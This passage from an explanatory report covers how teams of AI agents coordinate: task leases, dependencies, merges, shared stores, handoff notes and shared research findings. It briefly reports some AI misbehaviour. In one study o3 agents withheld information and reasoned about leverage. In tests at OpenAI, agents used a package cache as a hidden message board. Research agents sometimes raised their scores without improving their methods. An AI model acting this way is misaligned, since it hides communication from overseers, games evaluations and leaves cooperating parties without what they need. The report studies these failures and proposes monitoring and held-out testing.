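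The program that runs the agent can renew the lease automatically during long steps, but it would then also keep renewing the lease for an agent that is stuck in a loop. The coding-agent tool tx allows at most ten renewals per claim, which with five-minute leases would end a claim after 55 minutes. Other tasks never get started. AOF's *Task Lifecycle* describes a scheduler that sets a task aside after three failed attempts to hand it to an agent, because a broken task could otherwise keep returning to the queue for ever.

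A lease also has limits. In KiwiFS's *Task claims*, a claim stops other agents from claiming the same page, but any agent can still edit it, so the scheme relies on agents checking for a claim before they edit. A lease also does not undo what an agent did before it crashed. If agent 3 had already emailed the council, agent 5 might send the email again, so an agent that takes over should read the task's thread before it acts.

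A lease covers a task on the list, not the goal behind it, so two agents can hold valid leases on different tasks that serve the same goal. "Clean the harbour gauge" and "check the tide data for the harbour road" could be two such tasks. The documentation of Dibs, a small open-source tool, treats two agents pursuing the same goal as the waste to catch, while it considers two agents editing the same file normal.

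### Declaring what has to wait

An agent shouldn't be able to claim a forecasting task before the readings it needs have been cleaned. Vercel Board handles this with dependencies between tasks. According to Le Fil IA, a review can wait for a fix while unrelated work goes ahead.

The declarations also show how much time a group could save. Suppose that the harbour-road request has these five parts:

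| Part | Hours | Waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the gauge readings | 6 | Nothing |
| Collect past road closures | 4 | Nothing |
| Run the forecast | 5 | Clean readings |
| Compare the forecast with past closures | 1 | Forecast and closures |
| Write the council's report | 2 | Comparison |

One agent would need 18 hours. The longest chain of parts that must be done in order is cleaning, forecast, comparison and report, which takes 6 + 5 + 1 + 2 = 14 hours. Adding agents can't reduce the total below 14 hours unless someone divides the work differently. Two agents are enough to finish in that time, because one can collect the closures while the other cleans the readings. Having different agents clean different decades of readings at the same time would shorten the chain more than adding agents to the existing parts.

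A missing dependency is worse than an unnecessary one. If the orchestrator doesn't record that the forecast needs clean readings, an agent will run it on the raw ones and may well produce a believable but wrong figure. If it makes the closures wait for the readings unnecessarily, the job only takes longer. Two tasks that wait for each other will never start, but a program can detect this before the work begins.

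The operator also has to decide when a dependency counts as met. If it counts as met as soon as an agent reports finishing, the next agent may build on work that nobody has checked. AOF's scheduler has a separate review stage, and a task that needs review counts as done only after approval. For the harbour gauge, the forecast should wait for that approval.

### Merging the finished parts

Agents that work on the same files usually each edit their own copy, called a branch. When an agent finishes, it proposes its changes in a pull request, and merging the request adds them to the main version. If the main version has changed in the same place since the agent made its copy, the two versions conflict and someone has to reconcile them.

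In the game-building experiment, Anthropic found that the fraction of pull requests merged by the end fell as groups grew from 10 agents to 80, and steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, agents on Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and agents on Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Larger groups merge a smaller share partly because any two open changes can conflict, so the number of possible conflicts grows in the same way as the number of pairs of agents that can message each other.

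The newer models merged most of what they opened. That looks like better cooperation until one reads it beside Anthropic's other measure, code sharing, which is the extent to which agents work on files that others also wrote. Let w be the fraction of a file that an agent wrote itself, so that 1 − w is the fraction that others wrote. The agent's score averages 1 − w over all its files, and gives more weight to the files where it wrote more:

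code sharing = Σ w(1 − w) / Σ w

An agent that wrote 20 percent of each of two files scores (0.16 + 0.16) / (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.8. An agent that wrote all of one file and 10 percent of another scores (0 + 0.09) / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.08. Anthropic reports the score of the median agent in each group. Because of the weighting, small repairs to other agents' files barely count if an agent also has a large file of its own, so the measure probably misses some help.

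With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, the median agent wrote nearly all of the code in its own files. The agents' pull requests merged easily because changes to separate files can't conflict in the text, but the agents hardly worked together. The experiment doesn't show why these models came to work that way. Sonnet 5 was the exception, merging a large share of its pull requests even though its agents did a relatively large amount of work on the same files.

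Keeping to separate files can work well. Human programmers often divide a project so that each person can work alone, and it is the right plan for the institute's 40 council archives. It fails when the parts have to fit together and nobody has decided how. Sonnet 5's way of working didn't produce a good game either, so neither measure can replace looking at the product.

Two changes can merge without conflicts and still be incompatible. For example, if agent 3 changes the gauge heights from metres to centimetres and agent 5 adds a forecast script that expects metres, both changes merge cleanly because they are in different files, but the script reads every height as a hundred times too large. The platform should merge one change at a time and run a test after each, such as reproducing the known height of a past storm.

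Someone also has to approve the merge. In Replit, a finished task waits until the user reviews the changes and applies them to the main version. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes an Anthropic product that splits the work between agents. One agent repairs conflicts and failed tests but can't approve or merge anything. Another approves changes under a team-written policy, which can require a person's approval for particular kinds of change.

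Anthropic says its Claude Code team more than doubled its merged pull requests between June and September 2026, while the share it later reverted fell by more than 40 percent. Automated review was only one part of the team's process, and newer models may also have contributed, so the figures don't isolate the reviewing agents' effect.

### Agents that all choose the same thing

Agents that run on the same model and read the same instructions tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents came online at once, and 18 of them created a branch named "mvp-game-loop", which suggests that they had all decided to start with the game's basic loop. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents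 with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

A small calculation shows what this costs. Suppose eight agents each pick one of eight tasks without seeing the others' choices. If pᵢ is the chance that an agent picks task i, the expected number of tasks that get at least one agent is

Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)⁸]

If the agents choose at random, each pᵢ is 1/8 and the sum is about 5.3. If each agent has a 60 percent chance of picking the same favourite, as 18 out of 30 would suggest, and is equally likely to pick any of the other seven tasks, the sum falls to about 3.6. More than half of the tasks would have nobody working on them.

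Similar agents can also overload a resource they share. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity, and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote background programs that asked for a place up to 30 times per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Asking more often is a sensible way for a single agent to get a job through, but it stops working when all the agents do it.

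When requests are exact duplicates, a platform can do the work once and share the result. *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* describes how Abnormal AI, an email security company, does this. When one suspicious email reaches many people at a customer, requests to investigate it join the run already under way, or reuse its result if it has finished. Between 30 August and 28 October 2026, about 1.04 million duplicate requests reused finished results, or about 17,000 a day. This is the company's own count and not a controlled trial, but it is good evidence that the method can save a lot of work. The method depends on the platform recognizing that two requests are the same, which is easier for copies of an email than for two differently worded plans.

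Leases keep agents from duplicating tasks on a list. With the shared favourite in the calculation above, about four of the eight agents would get an error on their first claim because another agent held the task. They would have to pick again until all eight tasks had an agent. So far, the claims about how much leases improve the finished work come from sellers. Vercel says that the automated coding system behind its product v0, which it rebuilt on Board, now merges more than half of its pull requests, but this figure doesn't separate the effect of the leases from that of other changes.

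Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for a shared resource, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and the model's willingness to cooperate. It does not report testing a forum on the job queue. The agents that built ray tracers and compilers could already communicate, so a forum alone may not be enough. Anthropic also expects agents with different backgrounds to behave less alike, which is a reason to vary their instructions or, in a research group, their starting directions.

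Having the platform limit requests to the flooded queue seems safer than hoping that agents agree on a limit. Vercel Board can wake an agent when someone replies or a task's label changes, so the agent doesn't need to keep checking. The institute's manager could allow each agent one waiting request for the forecasting computers and, like Vercel Board, notify the agent when its turn comes.

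## Passing information between agents

The forecasting agent learns from a notification that its turn has come, but it still needs the clean readings and anything the cleaning agent learned that could affect the forecast. The cleaning agent can send a direct message, write a handoff (a summary for whichever agent does the next part) or put the material in a shared store, such as the institute's file store.

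### What each method keeps and loses

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct message | The sender's exact words, and the chance to ask a question back | Agents outside the conversation never see it, and it can drop out of the reader's history when the system cuts that history |
| Handoff | The conclusions, in a form short enough to read | Whatever the writer left out, which often includes how it reached the result |
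| Shared store | Whole files, for any agent with access, even after the writer has stopped | The context, unless each entry records who wrote it, when and why |

A handoff depends on the writer's guess about what the reader will need. The cleaning agent might not mention that its heights are measured from mean sea level, because this seems obvious. It may have stopped by the time the forecasting agent notices the omission and needs to ask. Saving the full file in the store helps, as long as the handoff includes its location.

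A shared store can hold everything, but an agent has to look in it at the right time. A stale read happens when an agent acts on a value that has changed since the agent read it. This can happen even if the store is always up to date, because an agent keeps the text of a file it has read in its history and may continue to work from that old text.

*An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes how ten engineers at Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, used agents to build a system that helps airlines recover from disruptions. The agents kept their plans in the shared code repository and at first pushed every small change to it. When one agent marked a line of a plan as in progress, the others left that line alone, and when it finished, they could read its notes on how it had done the work. Nobody had designed this way of coordinating. But the constant pushes overloaded the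 system that tests new code, so the engineers switched to pushing only larger, coherent changes, and the agents no longer got steady updates on each other's progress.

This is one team's account, without a comparison group, but the delay is easy to calculate. If agents push every 10 minutes and fetch the latest version every 5, the work they read is at most about 15 minutes old. If they push only after three hours of work, it can be more than three hours old. Edwards-Alexander concludes that agents should have a channel for progress notes separate from the code repository.

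Conflicting writes are harder to notice than stale reads. Suppose agents 3 and 5 both read version 7 of a list of harbour gauge faults in the institute's store. Agent 3 adds a gap in March 2021 and saves the list. Agent 5 then adds a broken sensor in 2008 and saves its own copy, which doesn't contain the March gap. This erases agent 3's entry, and neither agent gets an error message.

The store can prevent this by accepting a save only if the list is still at the version the agent read. Agent 5 would then get an error, read version 8 and add its fault to that list. Alternatively, the store could let agents add entries but never replace them. If two entries contradict each other, both stay visible, so somebody can find out which is right.

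### What protocols settle

A communication protocol is a set of rules for the form and order of messages. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) compares nine open-source protocols for language-model agents. The best known are probably Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which connects agents to each other.

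The comparison covers five features of a protocol: whether it connects an agent to another agent or to a tool, whether messages carry conversation or structured data, whether the connection tracks a session, how agents find each other, and how much the message format can vary. All the agent-to-agent protocols in the sample carry both conversation and structured data and track sessions. Two of the nine let agents negotiate a new format while running. The sample dates from July 2025, so individual protocols may have changed.

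Operators still have much to do after adopting a protocol. Sander and colleagues note that a protocol doesn't determine what the connected agents store long term, and they list privacy and policy enforcement as open problems. A standard format also doesn't guarantee that a message is useful. For example, a protocol can require a height to be a number in metres and still accept one measured from the wrong point, such as the harbour floor.

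### When agents don't share

Agents may not send what others need, even over a perfect channel. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this in a game where agents lost nothing by helping each other. Ten agents played for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information spread among them. Each agent always had two tasks, each needing four particular pieces, and a public directory listed who held what. Agents could request and send as many pieces as they liked without penalty, and a sender kept its own copy.

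An agent earned $10,000 for each finished task it submitted. It earned nothing for sending a piece of information to another agent, but every agent had instructions to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue.

The best strategy is for an agent to request all its missing pieces in one round, receive them from the others, and submit the task in the next round. Ten agents with two tasks each can therefore finish about 10 × 2 × (20 / 2) = 200 tasks. A program that followed this strategy finished 204, while ten agents running OpenAI's o3 finished 34, or 17 percent of that. The less capable o3-mini reached 50 percent.

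A low score could mean that the agents were unwilling to share or that they were bad at requesting pieces and submitting tasks. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system made all the requests and the agents only decided whether to fulfill them. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, and the agents decided what to request and when to submit. The table gives the results as rounded percentages of the program's score.

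| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |

The o3 agents did almost perfectly when they didn't have to send anything, so they could request pieces of information and finish tasks. They did badly when sending was all they had to do. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, by contrast, sent pieces readily but were poor at requesting them or submitting finished tasks.

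The agents' written reasoning also suggests that o3 withheld information on purpose. About 39 percent of its private notes explicitly mentioned withholding or leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything, so that it could "retain what I need". But it would have kept its own copy after sending the information, so some of the withholding may have come from misunderstanding the rules.

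Unwillingness to share also doesn't explain all the results. In the normal game, o3-mini answered about 95 percent of requests, yet its score fell from 50 to 17 percent when the system made the requests, which shouldn't have happened if unwillingness were the only problem. In the normal game, o3 submitted only 45 percent of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, a failure that has nothing to do with sharing.

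Paying the sender $1,000 for each piece of information nearly tripled o3's output, to about 100 tasks. Adding to the general instruction a specific one to request everything needed, send what others request and submit at once raised o3's output by 83 percent and doubled GPT-5-mini's. Preventing agents from seeing each other's earnings helped some models but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15 percent.

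The eight models date from 2025, and each group consisted of copies of one model, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The method is more useful, because an operator can have the platform answer all requests automatically for a day and see whether the group does much better. If it does, the agents had been failing to share information. The specific instruction is the easiest fix to try first.

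### Where conversations go wrong

Agents that are willing to share can still fail to put their information together. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave 11 models 32 kinds of puzzle, most of which a single agent could usually solve. They then split each puzzle between two copies of the same model, so that neither had enough to solve it alone, and let the two exchange messages. The collaboration tax is the score that is lost:

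tax = score of one agent with the whole puzzle − score of two agents with half each

Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The study also gave a single agent both halves in the same incomplete form that the pair received. This separates the difficulty of combining two partial descriptions from the difficulty of combining them through conversation.

| Kind of puzzle | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both halves | Two agents, half each |
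|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as a maze | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational, such as a family tree | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraints, such as a timetable | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

On the spatial puzzles, the tax was 0.748 − 0.426 = 0.322. Combining the halves accounted for 0.049, and the conversation accounted for the other 0.273, or 85 percent. Weaker models lost about half their solo score when they worked in pairs, and stronger ones lost less. On the constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents did slightly better than one agent.

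Sun and colleagues traced the losses to four stages of conversation, each of which an automated judge checked in every transcript.

The first is grounding, which means every claim comes from information one of the agents has. In one street-map puzzle, an agent swapped rows and columns when describing its own map and reported walls that didn't exist. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, so the pair planned a route around them.

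Querying means asking a partner for a specific missing fact. In one example, two agents each had six clues to a logic puzzle. They took turns announcing clues, but neither asked the other for one, and they got 1 of the 12 answers right.

The pair should then combine both views in one explicit statement before deciding anything, which Sun and colleagues call integration. In one maze, two agents agreed on a single step to the right and one ended the conversation, although they had never combined their maps.

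The last stage is re-derivation, in which the receiving agent works through the answer again instead of just agreeing. One agent drew a combined map with a wall at one square, then described that square as open in the route below the map. It ended the conversation in that message, before its partner could spot the contradiction.

About two-thirds of the failed conversations went wrong at two or more stages, so the stages aren't separate causes that an operator can count up. A better test is to change the agents' behaviour. Sun and colleagues added four rules to the instructions, one for each stage:

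- Give the source of every number, and mark anything without a source as assumed.
- Ask the partner a specific question early on.
- Write down the combined facts before proposing an answer.
- Don't finish until the other agent has shown its own calculation.

Together, the rules recovered about 38 percent of the loss (95 percent interval roughly 24 to 52). Without the rule about recalculating, they recovered 10 percent, while leaving out the rule about combined facts made almost no difference. The size of the benefit is uncertain. By this estimate the rules raised the average score by 0.079, but a comparison of conversation lengths over 31 of the puzzles puts the rise at only 0.037. The study covered only pairs of agents and artificial puzzles, so other jobs may go wrong at different stages.

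### Facts that only one agent knows

Agents that hold different evidence can still reach the wrong answer if their discussion concentrates on what they all know. In a hidden profile, the facts every agent knows favour the wrong option, while the facts known to only one agent favour the right one.

Suppose four of the institute's agents have to choose between two sites for a new tide gauge, the harbour wall (option A) and the old pier (option B). For simplicity, every fact counts equally.

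| Fact | Favours | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| The wall has electricity | A | All four |
| Lorries can reach the wall | A | All four |
| The wall is cheaper to build on | A | All four |
| Ferries make waves at the wall | B | Agent 1 |
| The wall is slowly sinking | B | Agent 2 |
| Repairs will close the wall for a year | B | Agent 3 |
| The pier has readings from an older gauge | B | Agent 4 |

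Each of the four agents sees the same three facts for A and a different fact for B, so they all start out favouring A. When they pool their facts, they have four for B and three for A.

The group needs all four private facts. If agent 4 doesn't mention the older gauge, the other three have three facts on each side and no reason to prefer B, so only agent 4 can see that B is better. If each agent has a 90 percent chance of mentioning its private fact, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent.

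Ordinary discussion also favours the shared facts, because more agents can bring them up. Suppose each agent has a 50 percent chance of mentioning each fact it knows. The chance that a fact comes up is then 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94 percent, if it is shared and 50 percent if it is private. On average, 2.8 facts for A and 2 for B would come up.

Even complete sharing can mislead a careless agent. If all four agents post everything they know, the forum will have twelve mentions of facts for A and four of facts for B. An agent that counts every mention will choose A, although it would choose B if it counted each fact once.

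Anthropic ran a test of this kind in which groups of four agents discussed choices such as whom to hire or which property to buy, then voted. Each model took part in 400 discussions. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents gave the right option a majority about 85 percent of the time, compared with between 17 and 36 percent for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100 percent of the time.

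A single agent could make the decision easily, so its difficulty doesn't explain the low scores. Most of the groups scored below 50 percent, so they would have done better to ignore the facts they started with, skip the discussion and toss a coin. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did much better, but they were still wrong about 15 percent of the time on decisions that a single agent almost never got wrong.

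Anthropic reports only the final votes, so it isn't clear how often agents kept their private facts to themselves and how often the others heard them and stuck to their first choice. If agents don't share their facts, the operator can have each one write down everything it knows before anyone states a preference. If the group hears the facts but ignores them, one agent could merge the lists, remove the repeats and decide from the result. This comes close to giving one agent all the facts, which is the better choice whenever they fit into its context. The merging agent also has to consider whether each fact is true, since a peer can be wrong or dishonest.

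### A store that nobody called shared

In the studies described so far, the agents knew that they had partners. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave when they don't know this. Each trial had four agents and one shared store, which the instructions described only as a place to save intermediate work. Nothing mentioned other agents. Two of the agents had self-contained arithmetic problems, and the other two each had half of a calculation.

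In one trial, agent 0 had to add up the digits of 861298 and agent 2 those of 659838. Both had to report the product of the two sums, but neither had the other's number. Both looked in the store and found it empty. Agent 0 then saved its sum, 34, under the name "C_B", and agent 2 saved 39 under "C_A". Both names came from their instructions. When they looked again, each read the other's entry and submitted 34 × 39 = 1326.

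Agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read each other's entries in all 50 trials, and both agents gave the right answer in 48. Claude Sonnet 5 agents read another agent's entry in only 2 of 50 trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro agents never did. Agents running the small Claude Haiku 4.5 read each other's entries in all 40 valid trials, so how advanced a model was doesn't explain the difference.

Two follow-up experiments show how the cooperation worked. The researchers ran both on two versions of the setup. A colleague built the second version from a written description, without access to the first.

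In one experiment, each agent had a private store, but the instructions were unchanged. GPT-6 Astra pairs never succeeded with private stores, although they had previously succeeded in 49 and 47 of 50 trials in the two versions.

In the other version, they removed the words "check your workspace again before submitting". The number of trials in which GPT-6 Astra agents read each other's entries fell from 50 to 1 in both versions. The agents still looked in the store at the start, when it was empty, but none looked again after its partner had saved something, so they were relying on a stale read. The agents also saved their results less often, so there was less to find.

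The main obstacle for other models was that they saved nothing. In 100 trials, Gemini 3.7 Flash agents with half of a calculation never saved their result. When the researchers put the partner's result in the store beforehand, Gemini 3.7 Flash pairs found it and gave the right answer in all 50 trials. Across the main experiments, an agent saw another agent's entry in a list in 501 trials, and in 493 of those an agent went on to read such an entry.

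Cooperation here means only that agents used each other's results, whether or not they intended to help. GPT-6 Astra agents saved their results just as often when the store was private, as one would expect if they were keeping notes for themselves. Abrahamsson and colleagues found that only 21 of the 381 agents that had read another agent's entry mentioned anyone else in their reasoning, and none of the 21 were GPT-6 Astra agents.

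The instructions also made cooperation easier by supplying names for the saved values. When agents chose their own names, they sometimes overwrote each other's work. Both self-contained agents in the trial above saved their answers as "eighth_term", so one of them read back 77 instead of its own 52. It noticed the error and submitted 52. In another set of trials, GPT-5-nano agents used names such as "calc" and "temp". They read other agents' values 76 times, and in 61 of those cases the agent was reading an entry it had written earlier and another agent had since overwritten.

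### Handoff notes and stores for the institute

A handoff note should give the next agent what it would otherwise have to ask about. Sun and colleagues' rules are a good starting point, though they tested them in two-way conversations, so it is a guess that they work as well in a note. For the harbour gauge, the cleaning agent could write:

- Result: hourly heights from 1990 to 2025, in the Measurements folder, version 8 of the file.
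- Units: metres above mean sea level.
- Changes: removed 212 impossible readings. The file lists each one with the reason.
- Assumed: the clock was on winter time throughout. I found no record of this.
- Not settled: a maintenance note suggests that readings since 2019 are 12 centimetres too high. I haven't subtracted anything, because Measurements may already have corrected the file.
- Check before use: the highest reading in the January 2005 storm should be 3.41 metres.
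- Questions: post them in the thread for this task.

The line about what is not settled matters most here, because without it the forecasting agent would have no reason to suspect the readings. The check gives the forecasting agent something to calculate for itself, since agreeing without recalculating was the most harmful habit in the puzzle study. It would catch a file in centimetres or one measured from the harbour floor, but not the possible 12-centimetre error, which began in 2019. The version number lets the forecasting agent see whether the file has changed since the cleaning agent wrote the note.

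The manager also has to decide which agents can use which parts of the store, because agents can still communicate through shared files when their messages are blocked. In July 2026, agents in tests at OpenAI used a cache of software packages as a message board.

Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend giving agents separate stores unless they are meant to share. Operators can't rely on models to ignore what they find, because even the models that rarely cooperated in the experiment readily used their partner's result once it was available. However, pairs with private stores never solved the problem.

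At the institute, each agent could have a private folder for rough work and each task a shared folder for results. Every file name in a shared folder could begin with the task and the agent, as in "harbour-road/agent-3/heights", so that two agents don't both save a file called "temp". The instructions should tell agents to save intermediate results in the shared folder and to look there again before they finish. The instruction to look again made a large difference for GPT-6 Astra, though not for every model.

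The store should also log the agent, time and version for every read and write. The manager can use this log to list each case where one agent read what another had written, and look for pairs of agents that had no reason to share. She should leave out cases where an agent went back to an entry it had once written itself, since most of those probably arose because two agents happened to use the same name for an entry.

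## Sharing discoveries

An agent that could use a discovery often doesn't know there is one to ask for, whereas an agent with half of a calculation knows it needs the other half. At the institute, the two agents using the harbour gauge for Modelling had no reason to ask whether anyone had moved it.

This is normal in research, because nobody can predict which results will matter to whom. If several agents look for a better way to forecast floods, each will try dozens of ideas, and learning of one agent's small success or dead end may save another a day of work.

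### Where the results go

A group of research agents can keep four kinds of shared record. A forum holds posts about what each agent has tried and found. A code archive holds the programs behind the posts, so other agents can run or extend them without rebuilding them from a description. A leaderboard ranks results by score. A library holds results that have passed a check, so agents can build on them without checking them again.

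*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a system from August 2026 with a forum, a code archive and a leaderboard. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on one fault in a small language model, such as sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong). Before they start, four other agents read the published research and write a shared survey of known methods. Each entry gives the steps and settings an agent needs to repeat the method.

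The five agents then work in rounds. An agent reads the survey and the leaderboard, ranks a few ideas, and writes a short paper and a program for the best one. After a monitoring agent approves the program, the first agent uses it to train the small model for about half an hour. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the result goes on the forum with a copy of the code. The agent starts its next round with an empty history, so it has to rely on the shared records and its own notes for anything it learned earlier.

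The agent that needs a stored finding may not read it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, tested three ways of giving research agents each other's findings. The first was a database that the agents could search by keyword, and the second was a more flexible search tool on a remote server. The third, which copied every finding into each agent's own workspace, worked best.

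Keyword search finds only what an agent thinks to look for, and the agents used the flexible tool as if it were a keyword search. With local copies, they could browse and come across findings they wouldn't have known to search for. Wen and colleagues noticed this while developing their system and did not test it at full scale, but it fits the harbour gauge example well, since neither of the Modelling agents would have searched for "gauge moved in 2019".

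However, copying everything can produce more text than an agent can read in one history. If eight agents each post ten findings of 300 words a day, they produce 24,000 words a day and pass that limit after a few weeks. The agents can still search and skim the files, and this would be much easier if each finding had a short title and a list of the data it concerns.

### What a post has to contain

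An agent can build on another agent's result only if it can understand the result, reproduce it and judge how far to trust it. A post therefore needs to include the claim, the method, the code, the score and what failed.

In Chen and colleagues' system, the short paper explains why the fault arises and why the method should fix it, cites at least five earlier works, and gives the training procedure, data and settings. The agent writes it before training the model, and the platform then freezes the text and posts it unchanged with the score, so the agent can't adjust its explanation to fit the result.

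A monitoring agent also compares the paper with the code. It rejects the method if the code differs materially from the paper or if the paper leaves out a detail that a reader would need to repeat the work. Approval covers only the version of the code that the agent checked. This check matters to the other agents as much as to the people in charge, because an agent that copies a method from a misleading description wastes a training run.

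Agents easily leave out failures, and a score alone gives little information about what went wrong. Wen and colleagues give the example of a method that scores badly because training became numerically unstable. The score makes the whole direction look useless, but an agent that reads the training log can see the cause, change a setting and perhaps get a good result.

Failures can also help agents correct the problem they are working on. *Prove2Me* (2026) describes an open platform where agents translate mathematics into a form that a computer can check. In one discussion there, an agent learned from theorems that had turned out to be false and proposed a correction to the statement it was working on.

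Suppose that three of the institute's agents are tuning Modelling's flood forecast, each from different settings. One of them could post:

- Claim: including wind direction lets the forecast reproduce more storms.
- Method: raise the water level by up to 20 centimetres in an east wind.
- Code: snapshot 31 in the archive, run on version 8 of the harbour readings.
- Score: 15 of the 20 tuning storms, up from 12, and 4 of 6 other storms, up from 3. One run.
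- Failed: wind speed without direction reproduced only 11 of the 20.
- Not tested: storms before 1995, because there are no wind records.

If Measurements later corrects the gauge file, the manager can use the version number to find every result that depends on the old readings. The counts show that the evidence is still weak, since one extra storm out of six could easily be luck. The other two agents can see from the failed attempt that they shouldn't spend a day on wind speed alone.

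### Nine agents on one research problem

Wen and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had four billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

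The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (trained model's score − weak model's score) / (best achievable score − weak model's score)

The best achievable score is what the strong model reaches when it trains on the correct answers. Suppose the weak model is right 60 percent of the time, and the strong model is right 80 percent of the time when trained on correct answers and 75 percent when trained on the weak model's answers. The PGR is then 15/20, or 0.75. A model with a PGR of 1 can still make mistakes, and in this example it would be wrong 20 percent of the time.

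Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum and a code archive. They submitted predictions to a remote server, which sent back a PGR. The forum posts and code copies were stored outside the workspaces so that no agent could delete them by accident.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their work took about 800 agent-hours and cost roughly $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

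The agents put in about seven times as many hours as the two researchers, who would have spent 112 hours if they worked eight hours a day for seven days. The researchers were also tuning known methods to get a baseline, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The result shows that a group of agents can make fast and fairly cheap progress on a problem with a clear score, but not how well people would have done with the same number of hours.

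This result also doesn't show whether sharing helped, because Wen and colleagues report no run in which the agents worked without the forum. Nine agents that never read each other's posts would also have had 800 hours and thousands of chances to find a good method.

The methods worked less well in other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, but the 0.5-point gain could have been due to chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have had a production test.

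Chen and colleagues' system tries to prevent agents from finding tricks that work on only one dataset. It scores each method on three to five benchmarks and combines the scores with a geometric mean. A method's score on each benchmark is the percentage of the gap it closes between the untrained model and a perfect result. A method that scores 80 percent on one benchmark and 5 percent on another would average 42.5 percent, but its geometric mean is only 20 percent. If a method makes no progress on any one benchmark, its combined score is zero.

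This pushed the agents towards methods that work more widely. On ten different faults, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. For every fault, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. By contrast, when groups working on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help) had only one benchmark to improve on, their best methods made almost no difference, on average, on the other benchmarks.

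Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much more realistic target than the small models. The agent closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But the agent was optimising for that same audit, so the comparison somewhat overstates how well it did. In both studies, agents sometimes raised their scores without improving the method, so an operator needs to test the winning results on data the agents couldn't access.

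### What sharing itself adds

Chen and colleagues also ran their system without the forum. On the sycophancy problem, five agents that could see each other's results closed 23.3 percent of the gap, compared with 17.1 percent for five that couldn't. Both figures are for the first 150 scored methods, so the two groups had about the same number of attempts. This is therefore a much better test of sharing than comparing a group with a single agent.

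However, there was only one run of each kind, and Chen and colleagues found that repeat runs differ by more than the forum's apparent effect. The same problem affects another result from the experiment, in which the score rose from 23.3 to 29.4 percent when the agents lost internet access and had only a stored survey. That change is as large as the forum's apparent effect, and there is no obvious reason why losing the internet should help. The experiment also removed the leaderboard and the forum together, so it couldn't have shown which of them mattered.

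Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities is also hard to interpret. The 45 agents with a forum found far more flaws than the independent agents, but they used more tokens and could choose where to look.

Anthropic says the agents in the group built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Yet they found new flaws at a roughly constant rate throughout. The rate might have risen if shared tools and tips had been making the agents steadily better, but the easiest flaws run out first, so the agents could have improved somewhat without the rate rising.

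A physics study shows in more detail how sharing changes the work. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used groups of up to 48 Claude Opus 5.5 agents to search for designs of fractional Chern insulators with a larger energy gap. In these materials, electrons act together in an unusual state that usually survives only at extremely low temperatures, and the energy gap determines how robust that state is. A design could include up to 756 adjustable numbers, some controlling the amplitude of the electrons' waves and others the phase.

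The agents shared ideas and results on a message board. A program calculated the gap for each design on several small simulated samples and rejected designs that lost the unusual state. Zhang and colleagues ranked the designs by their worst result:

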